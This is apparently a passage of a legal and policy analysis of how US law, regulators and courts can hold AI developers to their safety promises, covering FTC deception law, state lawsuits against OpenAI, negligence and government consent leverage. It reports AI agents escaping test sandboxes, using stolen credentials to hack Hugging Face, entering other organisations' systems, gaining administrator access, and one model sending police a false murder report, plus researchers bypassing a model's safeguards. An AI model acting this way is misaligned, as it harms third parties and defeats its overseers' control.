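In November the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most who answered the Chamber's question opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. One reason for caution is that the largest developers could use a shared safety standard to keep out smaller ones. The Cato Institute similarly complains that the accord gave smaller companies no part in shaping rules that may eventually govern them. Guidance would be quicker to issue and easier to withdraw than an exemption, but it would protect companies less, because their customers could still sue even if a regulator promised not to.

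## Can existing law hold a developer to its word?

Antitrust law may stop developers from agreeing to slow down together, but other laws that apply to every business can already hold a single developer to what it has told the public. They forbid conduct such as misleading customers, endangering the public and carelessly injuring people. Wildeford gives the example of a political consultant who used an AI copy of President Biden's voice in automated calls discouraging people from voting in New Hampshire. Election law had not dealt with such a case before, but the Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million under existing telephone law.

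### When a safety promise becomes a deceptive statement

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, explained in a 1983 policy statement what it must show to prove deception:

1. The company said something, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers.
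2. It would mislead consumers who interpreted it reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers bought or did.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone lost money.

Suppose a developer's website says that no model under test can reach the internet and that an engineer watches every test. If some test machines are connected to the internet and nobody watches them at night, both statements are false, and a reasonable reader would have believed them. Materiality is harder to prove. A subscriber who uses a chatbot to write emails may not care how its developer tests unreleased models, but a bank that gives the developer's software access to its computers probably does. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material, but the company can try to rebut that presumption.

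If a developer's website states only "We take safety extremely seriously", lawyers would call this puffery, meaning general praise that a reasonable buyer would not treat as a fact. The FTC would struggle to name any event that would make the sentence false. A phrase like "strict controls" falls between puffery and a specific factual claim. It has no fixed meaning, but it may imply at least that somebody was monitoring the developer's tests, and the FTC can act on misleading implications as well as false statements.

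Promises about the future are harder to enforce under deception law than statements about present practice. A company that promises to pause training if safeguards are not ready, and later changes its mind, was not necessarily being deceptive when it made the promise. The FTC would need evidence that the company never intended to keep the promise, or that it kept advertising it after abandoning it. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, so anyone who read the announcement knew the new policy. The FTC can therefore use deception law to punish a secret breach much more easily than to stop a company from openly withdrawing a promise.

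The FTC's pending case against the telehealth company Hims and Hers involves a secret breach, if the allegations are true. According to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026), the agency alleges that Hims shared customers' health information with Meta, Snap and others despite assurances that it protected their privacy. Seven states have joined the suit. A false assurance about testing AI models would fit the same legal theory, but the connection to customers is weaker because people harmed by a runaway test may never have bought anything from the developer.

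A first violation of Section 5 usually carries no fine. The FTC can order the company to stop, and it often negotiates a consent order that requires new practices and outside assessments for up to 20 years. If the company violates the order, it faces civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook accepted such an order on privacy in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated the order. A similar order would make an AI developer's voluntary promise binding, because the developer could not cancel the order on its own.

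The Cato Institute argues that public commitments have some force because the FTC might act on them. It also complains that nobody has said what sanctions would follow a breach, or whether a favourable audit would protect a company from a lawsuit. It warns that this leaves officials free to punish companies with little justification. The complaint is fair insofar as officials can choose which companies to pursue. But a company can contest the charge and appeal to a federal court, so the FTC cannot simply declare it guilty.

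### The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC began investigating AI developers in the summer of 2026. Ruberry (2026) reported the investigation in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* on 30 September, one day after the White House accord. About two weeks later, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are orders to produce evidence, much like subpoenas. The FTC also planned to send demands to third parties, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

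Each FTC demand ran to 50 pages, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. The FTC wanted records on security failures, safeguards and privacy, as well as the companies' promotional material. This combination suits a deception case, in which investigators compare what a company told the public with what its staff knew.

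In late October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies, which it did not name. The agency confirmed the demand to Anthropic but did not confirm whether OpenAI's leaders had received one, according to UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives*, which cites *The Hill*. Anthropic and OpenAI had by then disclosed that their AI systems had entered other organisations' computers without human instruction. Anthropic had also reported that one of its models sent Philadelphia police a false murder report.

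By early December the FTC had not announced a complaint against either company. The agency can demand evidence without first finding that anyone broke the law, and investigations of this kind can take years.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI after the company announced on 21 July 2026 that its AI had escaped from a sandbox, a testing environment that should have been isolated, and hacked into Hugging Face. OpenAI said that the AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the models involved included GPT-5.6 and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. They were running as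 agents, which carry out tasks by operating software themselves. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

OpenAI does not dispute that the attack happened. It called the attack a "warning shot" in August and admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The legal dispute is about what the company should have foreseen, what it told the public and what a court should make it do.

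Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened an investigation in September and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher figure than it had disclosed publicly. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

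#### The unfair-competition claim

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and a plaintiff needs to prove only one of the three. Despite the law's name, a case does not have to involve harm to a competitor. California Attorney General Bonta's office has used it against carmakers in *People v. Hyundai* and against distributors of code for 3D-printed guns in *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al.*

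The part of the claim about misleading statements bears most directly on whether OpenAI can be held to its word. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict controls and with constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The phrase "constant oversight" helps the state more, because logs and staff schedules could show whether anyone was watching. OpenAI might call "strict controls" puffery, although its admission about monitoring would weaken that argument.

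California also alleges that OpenAI let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. In June, for example, a month before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI models allegedly took non-public data from Australian government websites. The state also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. If a court accepts that the company knew of earlier escapes, OpenAI will find it harder to present the July attack as a surprise. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

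#### The public-nuisance claim

A public nuisance is an activity or condition that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people. Traditional examples include blocking a road and polluting a river. A court decides whether the interference is unreasonable by weighing the harm against the conduct's social value. California argues that the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing. Because this argument concerns only unsafe testing, the state does not have to claim that AI research as a whole does more harm than good.

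Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends beyond its traditional uses. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because the company did not control the drugs after selling them. California's claim against OpenAI avoids that problem because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

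The state may find it harder to show that the nuisance affects a considerable number of people. The July attack hit a single company, though many people use its platform. Bonta relies on the risk of later attacks reaching power grids, hospitals or banks. A court can stop a threatened nuisance before it does its full damage, but the state will need evidence that the threat is real and that it comes from OpenAI's practices.

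#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that California seemed to have picked on one company for a problem that every large AI developer had recognised. This is partly true, since Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked into places they should not have. But it does little to answer the deception claim, because a company can't excuse a false statement about its own tests by pointing to other companies' accidents. The comparison may help OpenAI more by showing that even careful developers have such accidents.

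Pusateri also said that since July OpenAI had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. These steps could persuade a judge that a strict order is no longer necessary, but they do not determine whether OpenAI broke the law before taking them.

The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI obstructed the investigation. Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI replies that it has briefed his office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). No court has ruled on any of these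 allegations.

### What California could win

California seeks civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation that it proves at trial. If a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be

80 × $2,500 = $200,000 per defendant

or $400,000 for the two named defendants together. This would be trivial for OpenAI. The maximum for a single violation of California's SB 53 is 400 times the $2,500 at stake here.

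The total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack separately, at $2,500 per violation, that attack alone would cost each defendant $1.75 million. It could also count misleading statements or the people they reached. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted misleading brochures and other marketing materials, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million at $1,250 per violation. A $1 billion penalty against one OpenAI defendant would require 400,000 violations at $2,500 each. A court could conceivably reach that number by counting users who read a false assurance, but not by counting incidents.

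The state also wants OpenAI to return money that it acquired through unfair competition and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Lawyers call the surrender of profits disgorgement. It can involve far larger sums than the penalties, but it has a weakness as a deterrent. With *G* as the gain from a breach and *p* as the chance of detection, as before, the penalty is now *G* plus a fine *f*, so the deterrence condition becomes

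*p* × (*G* + *f*) ≥ *G*

which means that

*f* ≥ *G* × (1 − *p*)/*p*

If the chance of detection is 50% and the company gains $500 million from a breach, removing the expected profit requires a fine of at least $500 million on top of repaying the gain. If the chance is 90%, the fine must still be at least about $56 million. Without a fine, a company that might escape detection would expect to profit from the breach, because the worst outcome would be losing what it had gained. A court would also struggle to calculate the gain, since it is hard to say how much of a model's revenue came from careless testing.

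An injunction would probably matter most. California wants the court to make OpenAI set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. If OpenAI disobeyed such an order, the court could hold it in contempt and impose further penalties until it complied. The order would turn an assurance of constant oversight into a binding commitment, if the judge wrote it precisely enough. An order to keep test machines off the internet, record every agent's actions and report an escape within 24 hours would be much easier to enforce than one to maintain "adequate safeguards", which would leave OpenAI and the state to argue about what was adequate.

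Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the suit could also produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. This would supply some of the verification that voluntary promises lack. Myrow points out that the public may learn much less if the case settles before trial.

### Negligence and the standard of care

A person injured by a developer can also sue for negligence, whether or not the developer promised anything. The plaintiff must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the injury by that failure. Wildeford describes three situations that legal scholars consider suitable for such claims. A careless developer's AI might create a computer worm that spreads widely, an AI system might pursue its goal in a harmful way, or a developer might omit reasonable safeguards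 against criminals who misuse its model.

Judges often think about reasonable care in terms that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability *P* of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose that monitoring a series of tests costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $50 million accident from 10% to 2%. The monitoring prevents an expected loss of $4 million (8% × $50 million), twice its cost, so a developer that omits it is careless. This comparison is hard to make for frontier AI because nobody knows the probability of an accident with much confidence, and experts' estimates of the worst harms differ enormously.

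Published industry practice gives courts concrete evidence of what care is reasonable. For example, most of the company frameworks that METR reviewed contained conditions for halting deployment, and a plaintiff could cite them against a developer that had none. But common practice is not conclusive, because a whole industry can lag behind what is reasonable. In a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm, Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend weak monitoring merely by showing that every other developer's monitoring was also weak. A company's own documents, such as a record that its researchers had asked for better monitoring, can also count against it.

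California has barred developers from avoiding liability by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). The plaintiff must still prove that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. A business that loses only money, without injury or damage to its property, often cannot recover it in negligence. If a developer skips a promised test and no harm results, nobody has a negligence claim.

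Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for negligence, deceptive practices, public nuisance and more over harm it attributes to ChatGPT, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. A penalty that would hardly affect a large company may be much more worrying to the person who makes its decisions.

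### The suit to halt development

On 12 November 2026, four days before California sued, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in the same court, seeking a much broader order. They want an immediate injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model.

The nonprofits also rely on the Unfair Competition Law. They argue that the companies violate California's public policy on safe AI development, create a public nuisance and endanger the integrity of other people's computer systems. Much of their evidence is the companies' own statements, including warnings by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and SpaceX's Elon Musk that AI could destroy civilisation. Such warnings show that the companies knew of a danger, but do not by themselves show that continuing is unreasonable,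 since an executive may believe both that AI is dangerous and that the world is safer if careful companies build it.

Private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits therefore point to the resources they diverted from other work to deal with AI harms, as described in Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. A 2023 California Supreme Court decision helps them because it allowed a medical association to sue the insurer Aetna after the association had diverted staff time to oppose one of Aetna's policies.

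The remedy is harder to justify. A judge would have to define "more capable" for models that improve at some tasks and not at others. California courts can also decline an unfair-competition claim that would require them to settle complex economic policy, and a freeze on the state's most valuable industry looks like such a case. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, when a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to block ChatGPT there until the company proved it had adequate safety measures. OpenAI called AI regulation a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to the resident's account in Today Headline, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

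The suit has one advantage over a case against a single developer, because an order that stopped all five companies at once would remove each one's fear of falling behind the other four. But developers outside the suit, including those in China, could continue. A narrower order requiring all five to monitor their agents to a common standard would be easier for a judge to defend and would still burden them roughly equally.

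### Do courts act too late?

Most lawsuits begin after someone has suffered harm, and many take years. The FTC sued Meta in 2020 over its acquisitions of possible rivals and lost in November 2025. The judge relied partly on how much social media had changed in the meantime. Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, report that many observers saw a basic mismatch between the pace of antitrust cases and that of technology. AI models change faster than social networks, so a final judgment about a 2026 model may come after people have stopped using the model.

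Courts can act sooner through temporary orders. On 5 November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring, a court froze the assets of an alleged debt-collection fraud and put the company under a receiver while the FTC's case continued. But such an order is easier to obtain against a suspected fraud than against a major developer whose conduct raises new legal questions. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the request was still pending in mid-November.

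After Florida made that request, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The July attack had already given the company enough reason to pause, so the timing does not prove that the lawsuit was the cause. Still, the prospect of liability can change a company's conduct long before a verdict.

Existing law can deter a series of moderate accidents, but the threat of liability is too weak to deter a catastrophic one, because no court could make a company pay for it in full. Nonprofits cite a filing in which Anthropic warned that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Preventing the first catastrophe would therefore require other means, such as checks before a developer trains or releases a model.

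### Can judges assess the technology?

Few judges know how to secure a sandbox or evaluate an AI agent, so a judge might accept useless safeguards or forbid harmless research.

Judges regularly decide technical cases with the help of expert witnesses, and they can revise their orders as they learn more. In a copyright case against OpenAI, a federal court in New York ordered the company in May 2025 to keep records of its models' output that it would otherwise have deleted. Days later the judge refused to narrow the order, but in October approved a compromise that ended the general duty and kept a more limited one. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* treats this as a sign that courts will adapt when the parties document what is technically feasible.

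The example is encouraging but fairly easy, because the dispute was about storing data. Even OpenAI's own engineers were wrong about whether a new model could escape from its testing environment. A judge could appoint a qualified independent monitor and focus on whether the company obeys the monitor. Deception claims also require less technical judgement than negligence claims. To decide whether OpenAI provided "constant oversight", a judge has to compare a public statement with the company's records, without working out how much oversight would have been safe.

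### Does liability discourage promises?

If courts punish companies for breaking specific promises but not vague ones, a cautious lawyer will advise a developer to promise as little as possible. Suppose a detailed promise to run safety tests would bring in $10 million of extra business. The developer estimates a 20% chance of breaking the promise, a 50% chance of being caught if it does, and a $200 million penalty if caught. The expected cost is 0.2 × 0.5 × $200 million, or $20 million, so the developer does better by saying nothing. A less careful competitor that never intended to run the tests would also say nothing, and would face no deception claim.

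This is a serious problem for any policy that relies on deception law alone. Negligence and nuisance law reduce it because they also apply to companies that make no promises. If a court would impose the same $200 million on a developer that skipped a reasonable test without having promised it, the developer would save nothing by staying silent and could win extra business by making the promise. The FTC can also act against an unfair practice that causes substantial injury, even if the company made no claim about it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework in any case.

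Developers still have some incentive to stay silent, since a detailed promise can help a plaintiff prove that the company knew about a precaution and thought it worth taking. But the plaintiff may be able to prove the same thing from internal messages, which the developer would have to hand over in discovery.

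## What can governments obtain when a company needs their consent?

Lawsuits usually come after the harm, but officials can act earlier by asking for commitments before they grant something a company needs. The attorneys general of California and Delaware used this leverage in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to restructure and they could object. Federal officials used it in 2026, when they forced two of Anthropic's models off the market and then persuaded OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models.

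### How much will a company concede?

Suppose that a government's consent is worth an amount *W* to a company, and that the conditions attached to it would cost the company *C*. If the company rejects the conditions, the government objects, and a court upholds the objection with probability *r*. The dispute also costs the company *D* in legal fees and lost time, whoever wins. Accepting the conditions is worth *W* − *C* to the company, and fighting them is worth (1 − *r*)*W* − *D*. The company does at least as well by accepting if

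*C* ≤ *rW* + *D*

Suppose a government's consent is worth $20 billion to a company, the government has a 30% chance of winning a dispute over it, and the dispute would cost the company $2 billion. The company should accept conditions that cost it up to $8 billion, which is its expected loss of $6 billion plus the cost of the dispute. Even if the government had no chance of winning, the company should accept conditions costing up to $2 billion to avoid the dispute. Officials with a weak legal case can therefore obtain a lot from a company if delay would be very expensive for it.

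The formula predicts only what a company will sign. Once the company has consent, it may be able to keep *W* and save *C* by ignoring the conditions. As with any other promise, whether it does so depends on the chance of detection and the size of the penalty.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as AI that does most economically valuable work better than people. OpenAI later moved its business into a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled, and in 2024 it planned to end that control.

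Charity law gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California grounds to object to OpenAI's recapitalization. A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, but the people it exists to help can rarely sue if it does not, so the law lets an attorney general act for them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the beneficiaries in this case as all of humanity. California could also act because its charity statute covers out-of-state nonprofits that hold assets there.

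OpenAI needed a quick answer because SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had said it might cut a planned investment from as much as $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. OpenAI made its most important concession in 2025, before the final negotiations, when it agreed that the nonprofit would keep control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. Jennings credits this change to pressure from her office and California's. OpenAI supports her account, writing that it made several changes after nearly a year of talks with the two offices.

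Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) that California's investigation had lasted a year and a half. Both states promised not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, subject to conditions, but neither gave it a licence.

### What OpenAI agreed to

California Department of Justice (2025) set out the conditions in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025, and Delaware obtained most of the same commitments. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole power to appoint directors of the company, OpenAI Group PBC. It can also remove them, though Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, notes that its power to do so is not exclusive.

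#### Safety decisions based only on the mission

Under the memorandum, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. Directors of a public benefit corporation must normally balance its public purpose against shareholders' financial interests, and usually only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue if the directors get the balance wrong. If two more months of testing would cost OpenAI $500 million in sales, the directors could not treat the shareholders' loss as a reason to release the model now.

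This forbids only a reason for a decision, so directors could make the same decision for a different reason. A director could argue that OpenAI needs the $500 million for safety research, or that a delay would let a less careful company take the lead. Both arguments are about the mission, and a director might sincerely believe either. To prove a breach, the state would probably need minutes or messages in which directors discussed profit for its own sake.

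The directors' duty also depends on how the mission is worded. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's latest tax filing left the word "safely" out of the mission, though every earlier filing had included it. The omission need not change the directors' duty, because the memorandum refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not the tax filings. Delaware's announcement also describes the mission as including safe development.

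#### A committee that can halt releases

The Safety and Security Committee has more definite powers. It belongs to the nonprofit's board, and a contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. OpenAI must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

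It is less clear whether the committee can stop a test. The clause on halting mentions only releases, but the approval right covers the processes for developing models as well as deploying them. The contract might settle this, but OpenAI has not published it. The question became important in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

#### Meetings, notice and a court

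Members of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior staff of the company every three months. The nonprofit must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to any of these changes:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- an amendment that weakens the nonprofit's special shares, which carry its right to appoint directors
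- a move of either headquarters out of California

The attorney general can hire experts to examine such a change at the nonprofit's expense, and the notice does not count until it contains every material fact. This gives the state time to ask a court to intervene, but the state cannot veto the change itself. The list does not expressly include removing the mission-only rule from the company's charter, though doing so would contradict the rest of the memorandum.

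San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes over the memorandum, which ends only if both OpenAI and the state consent in writing. That makes it a binding commitment, but it sets no fines. If the state proved a breach, the most likely remedy would be a court order to comply, with penalties for contempt if OpenAI disobeyed. The memorandum also does not provide for an independent monitor inside the company, which agreements with CFIUS can include.

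Several clauses describe an arrangement without promising to maintain it, which leaves room for argument. The clause on safety decisions, for example, records that the company's charter contains the mission-only rule. A lawyer for OpenAI might argue that this was true when OpenAI signed and that the clause required nothing more. The state could reply that it would hardly have dropped its objection in return for a rule that OpenAI could delete the next day. The state's reading seems better, but a sentence beginning "OpenAI shall not remove" would have avoided the argument.

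The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and help it instead if that project is safety-conscious, shares OpenAI's values and comes close to building AGI first. This could be an extraordinary commitment, but the memorandum doesn't specify who would decide whether a competitor met these conditions.

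### Has OpenAI complied?

Not For Private Gain (2026) used public information to assess twenty of the commitments in September 2026. It rated five as met and presumed that OpenAI was meeting another eight. It rated three as potentially breached and one as partly met, and could not yet judge the other three. The coalition is a critic of OpenAI, so its finding only potential breaches is some evidence in the company's favour. But it could confirm full compliance with only a quarter of the commitments. The attorneys general may know much more from their meetings, but nobody has published what they learn there.

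The best evidence that the safety committee has real power comes from Kolter, who testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay to a model twice, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain found no public details of when or why the committee made these requests. The committee had held its authority since September 2024, so the memorandum may have preserved an existing practice rather than created a new one, which is still useful because OpenAI can no longer quietly end it.

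OpenAI has disclosed much less about the committee's part in the events that led to the Hugging Face attack. The coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes. Its members are part-time directors, and there was no public sign that the nonprofit had hired staff to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit could remedy this under the memorandum, which requires the company to provide the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably requires, free of charge. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides.

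The board may not see oversight as its main job. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", even though its committee can halt a release.

#### The second independent director

OpenAI had a year from the restructuring to ensure that a second director, besides Kolter, served only on the nonprofit's board. It had not done so when Not For Private Gain completed its review. Two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had become directors in July, but the OpenAI Foundation announced that they were joining both boards.

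OpenAI then met the condition on 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano also joined the safety committee and attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. The appointment deprived the federal government of some of his help. He advises the federal centre that tests frontier models, but must now stay out of all its model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI.

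*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from the agreement's first anniversary, calls the appointment the bare minimum because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards. That is a fair criticism of the board's independence, but the clause required one additional director by a certain date, and anyone can see that OpenAI complied. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it has complied with the more important clause, which requires safety decisions to consider only the mission.

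#### Why California turned to other laws

The promised meetings did not give California all the information it wanted. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced in late September that the state had demanded evidence from OpenAI about incidents involving its models. Attorney General Bonta's November suit, set out in the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, also relied on general laws against unfair competition and nuisance.

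The memorandum leaves the state free to bring such cases, and unfair-competition law allows civil penalties, which the memorandum does not provide. The memorandum may still help the state in court, because the Foundation will find it harder to argue that testing was the company's business alone when its own committee had authority to oversee it.

Charity law applies to few other developers, because Google and Anthropic are not nonprofits. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares these two companies with OpenAI and argues that all three, whatever their structure, ultimately put money ahead of their missions when the two conflict. Kolter's two delays may be a counterexample, but a weak one unless they cost OpenAI a significant amount.

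### Executive Order 14409

The federal government had no restructuring to approve, and no statute required developers to get its consent before releasing a model. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary scheme. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of a model's hacking abilities to decide whether the model was a "covered frontier model". The developer would then give the government access for up to thirty days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", chosen jointly by the developer and officials. The Treasury and the security agencies had until 1 August to work out the details with developers.

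Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the thirty days end when trusted partners may receive the model, not when the public may. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long they may have exclusive access. A developer and the government could therefore agree to keep a model from the public indefinitely.

The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This was a political choice, but it was also legally necessary because the order invokes no statute. Just Security predicted that courts would immediately stop a permit system without a plausible statutory basis.

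### The June order against Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power: export controls, which let it forbid a company to give certain technologies to foreign persons, even inside the United States. Its Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to withhold two models, Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to the Atlantic Council, the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

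The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. Officials feared that others could use the same method for attacks. Anthropic replied that other available models could perform the same tasks, and that people defending computer systems did them routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter.

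Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would be available only to approved American organisations. An official could check the last condition by comparing a list of customers with a list of approvals. But "coordinate" could mean anything from a telephone call to a government veto. The two sides negotiated in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether they defined the term more precisely.

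The formula above helps explain why Anthropic would negotiate. Lévesque cites a filing that put the company's revenue at $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That averages about $120 million a day, or $2.3 billion over a period as long as the nineteen-day shutdown. Only part of that revenue came from the two models, but *D* was still large and would have grown with each day of a court case. The government could therefore expect concessions even if its legal position was uncertain.

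### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

While Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request but without any public order requiring it, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman posted that this was "bad news" and that the company had planned to open the model to everyone. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report of 8 July, twelve days after the limited release, that the administration had approved a broad launch.

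On the day of the limited release, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the situation de facto involuntary licensing, meaning that developers needed permission in practice even though no law required it. Its main complaint was that nobody knew how to qualify, and that the administration did not seem to know which safety practices would satisfy it. This criticism is not simply partisan, since the foundation leans right and the Center for American Progress leans left. The description fits the events, although OpenAI did not test what would happen if it refused.

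The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, set out what a developer, customer or member of Congress should be able to learn from such a framework:

- which capabilities bring a model under review
- how long a review can last, and what happens when the time runs out
- who can join the roughly 100 organisations that already have early access
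- how a developer can challenge a decision
- what officials will tell the public

In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October and asked whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two assessments are not independent. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported that the secrecy continued in early November.

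### The case for emergency power

If a model enabled unskilled people to attack hospitals or banks, leaving it on the market until a new statute passed would give them more time to do so. Congress had not given any official a specific power to suspend such a model. According to the Atlantic Council, an unnamed White House official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate.

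The critics accept much of this. De Mooy considers security review before release reasonable in principle, because governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses. The Center for American Progress acknowledges that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. They mainly object that officials used this power without public rules.

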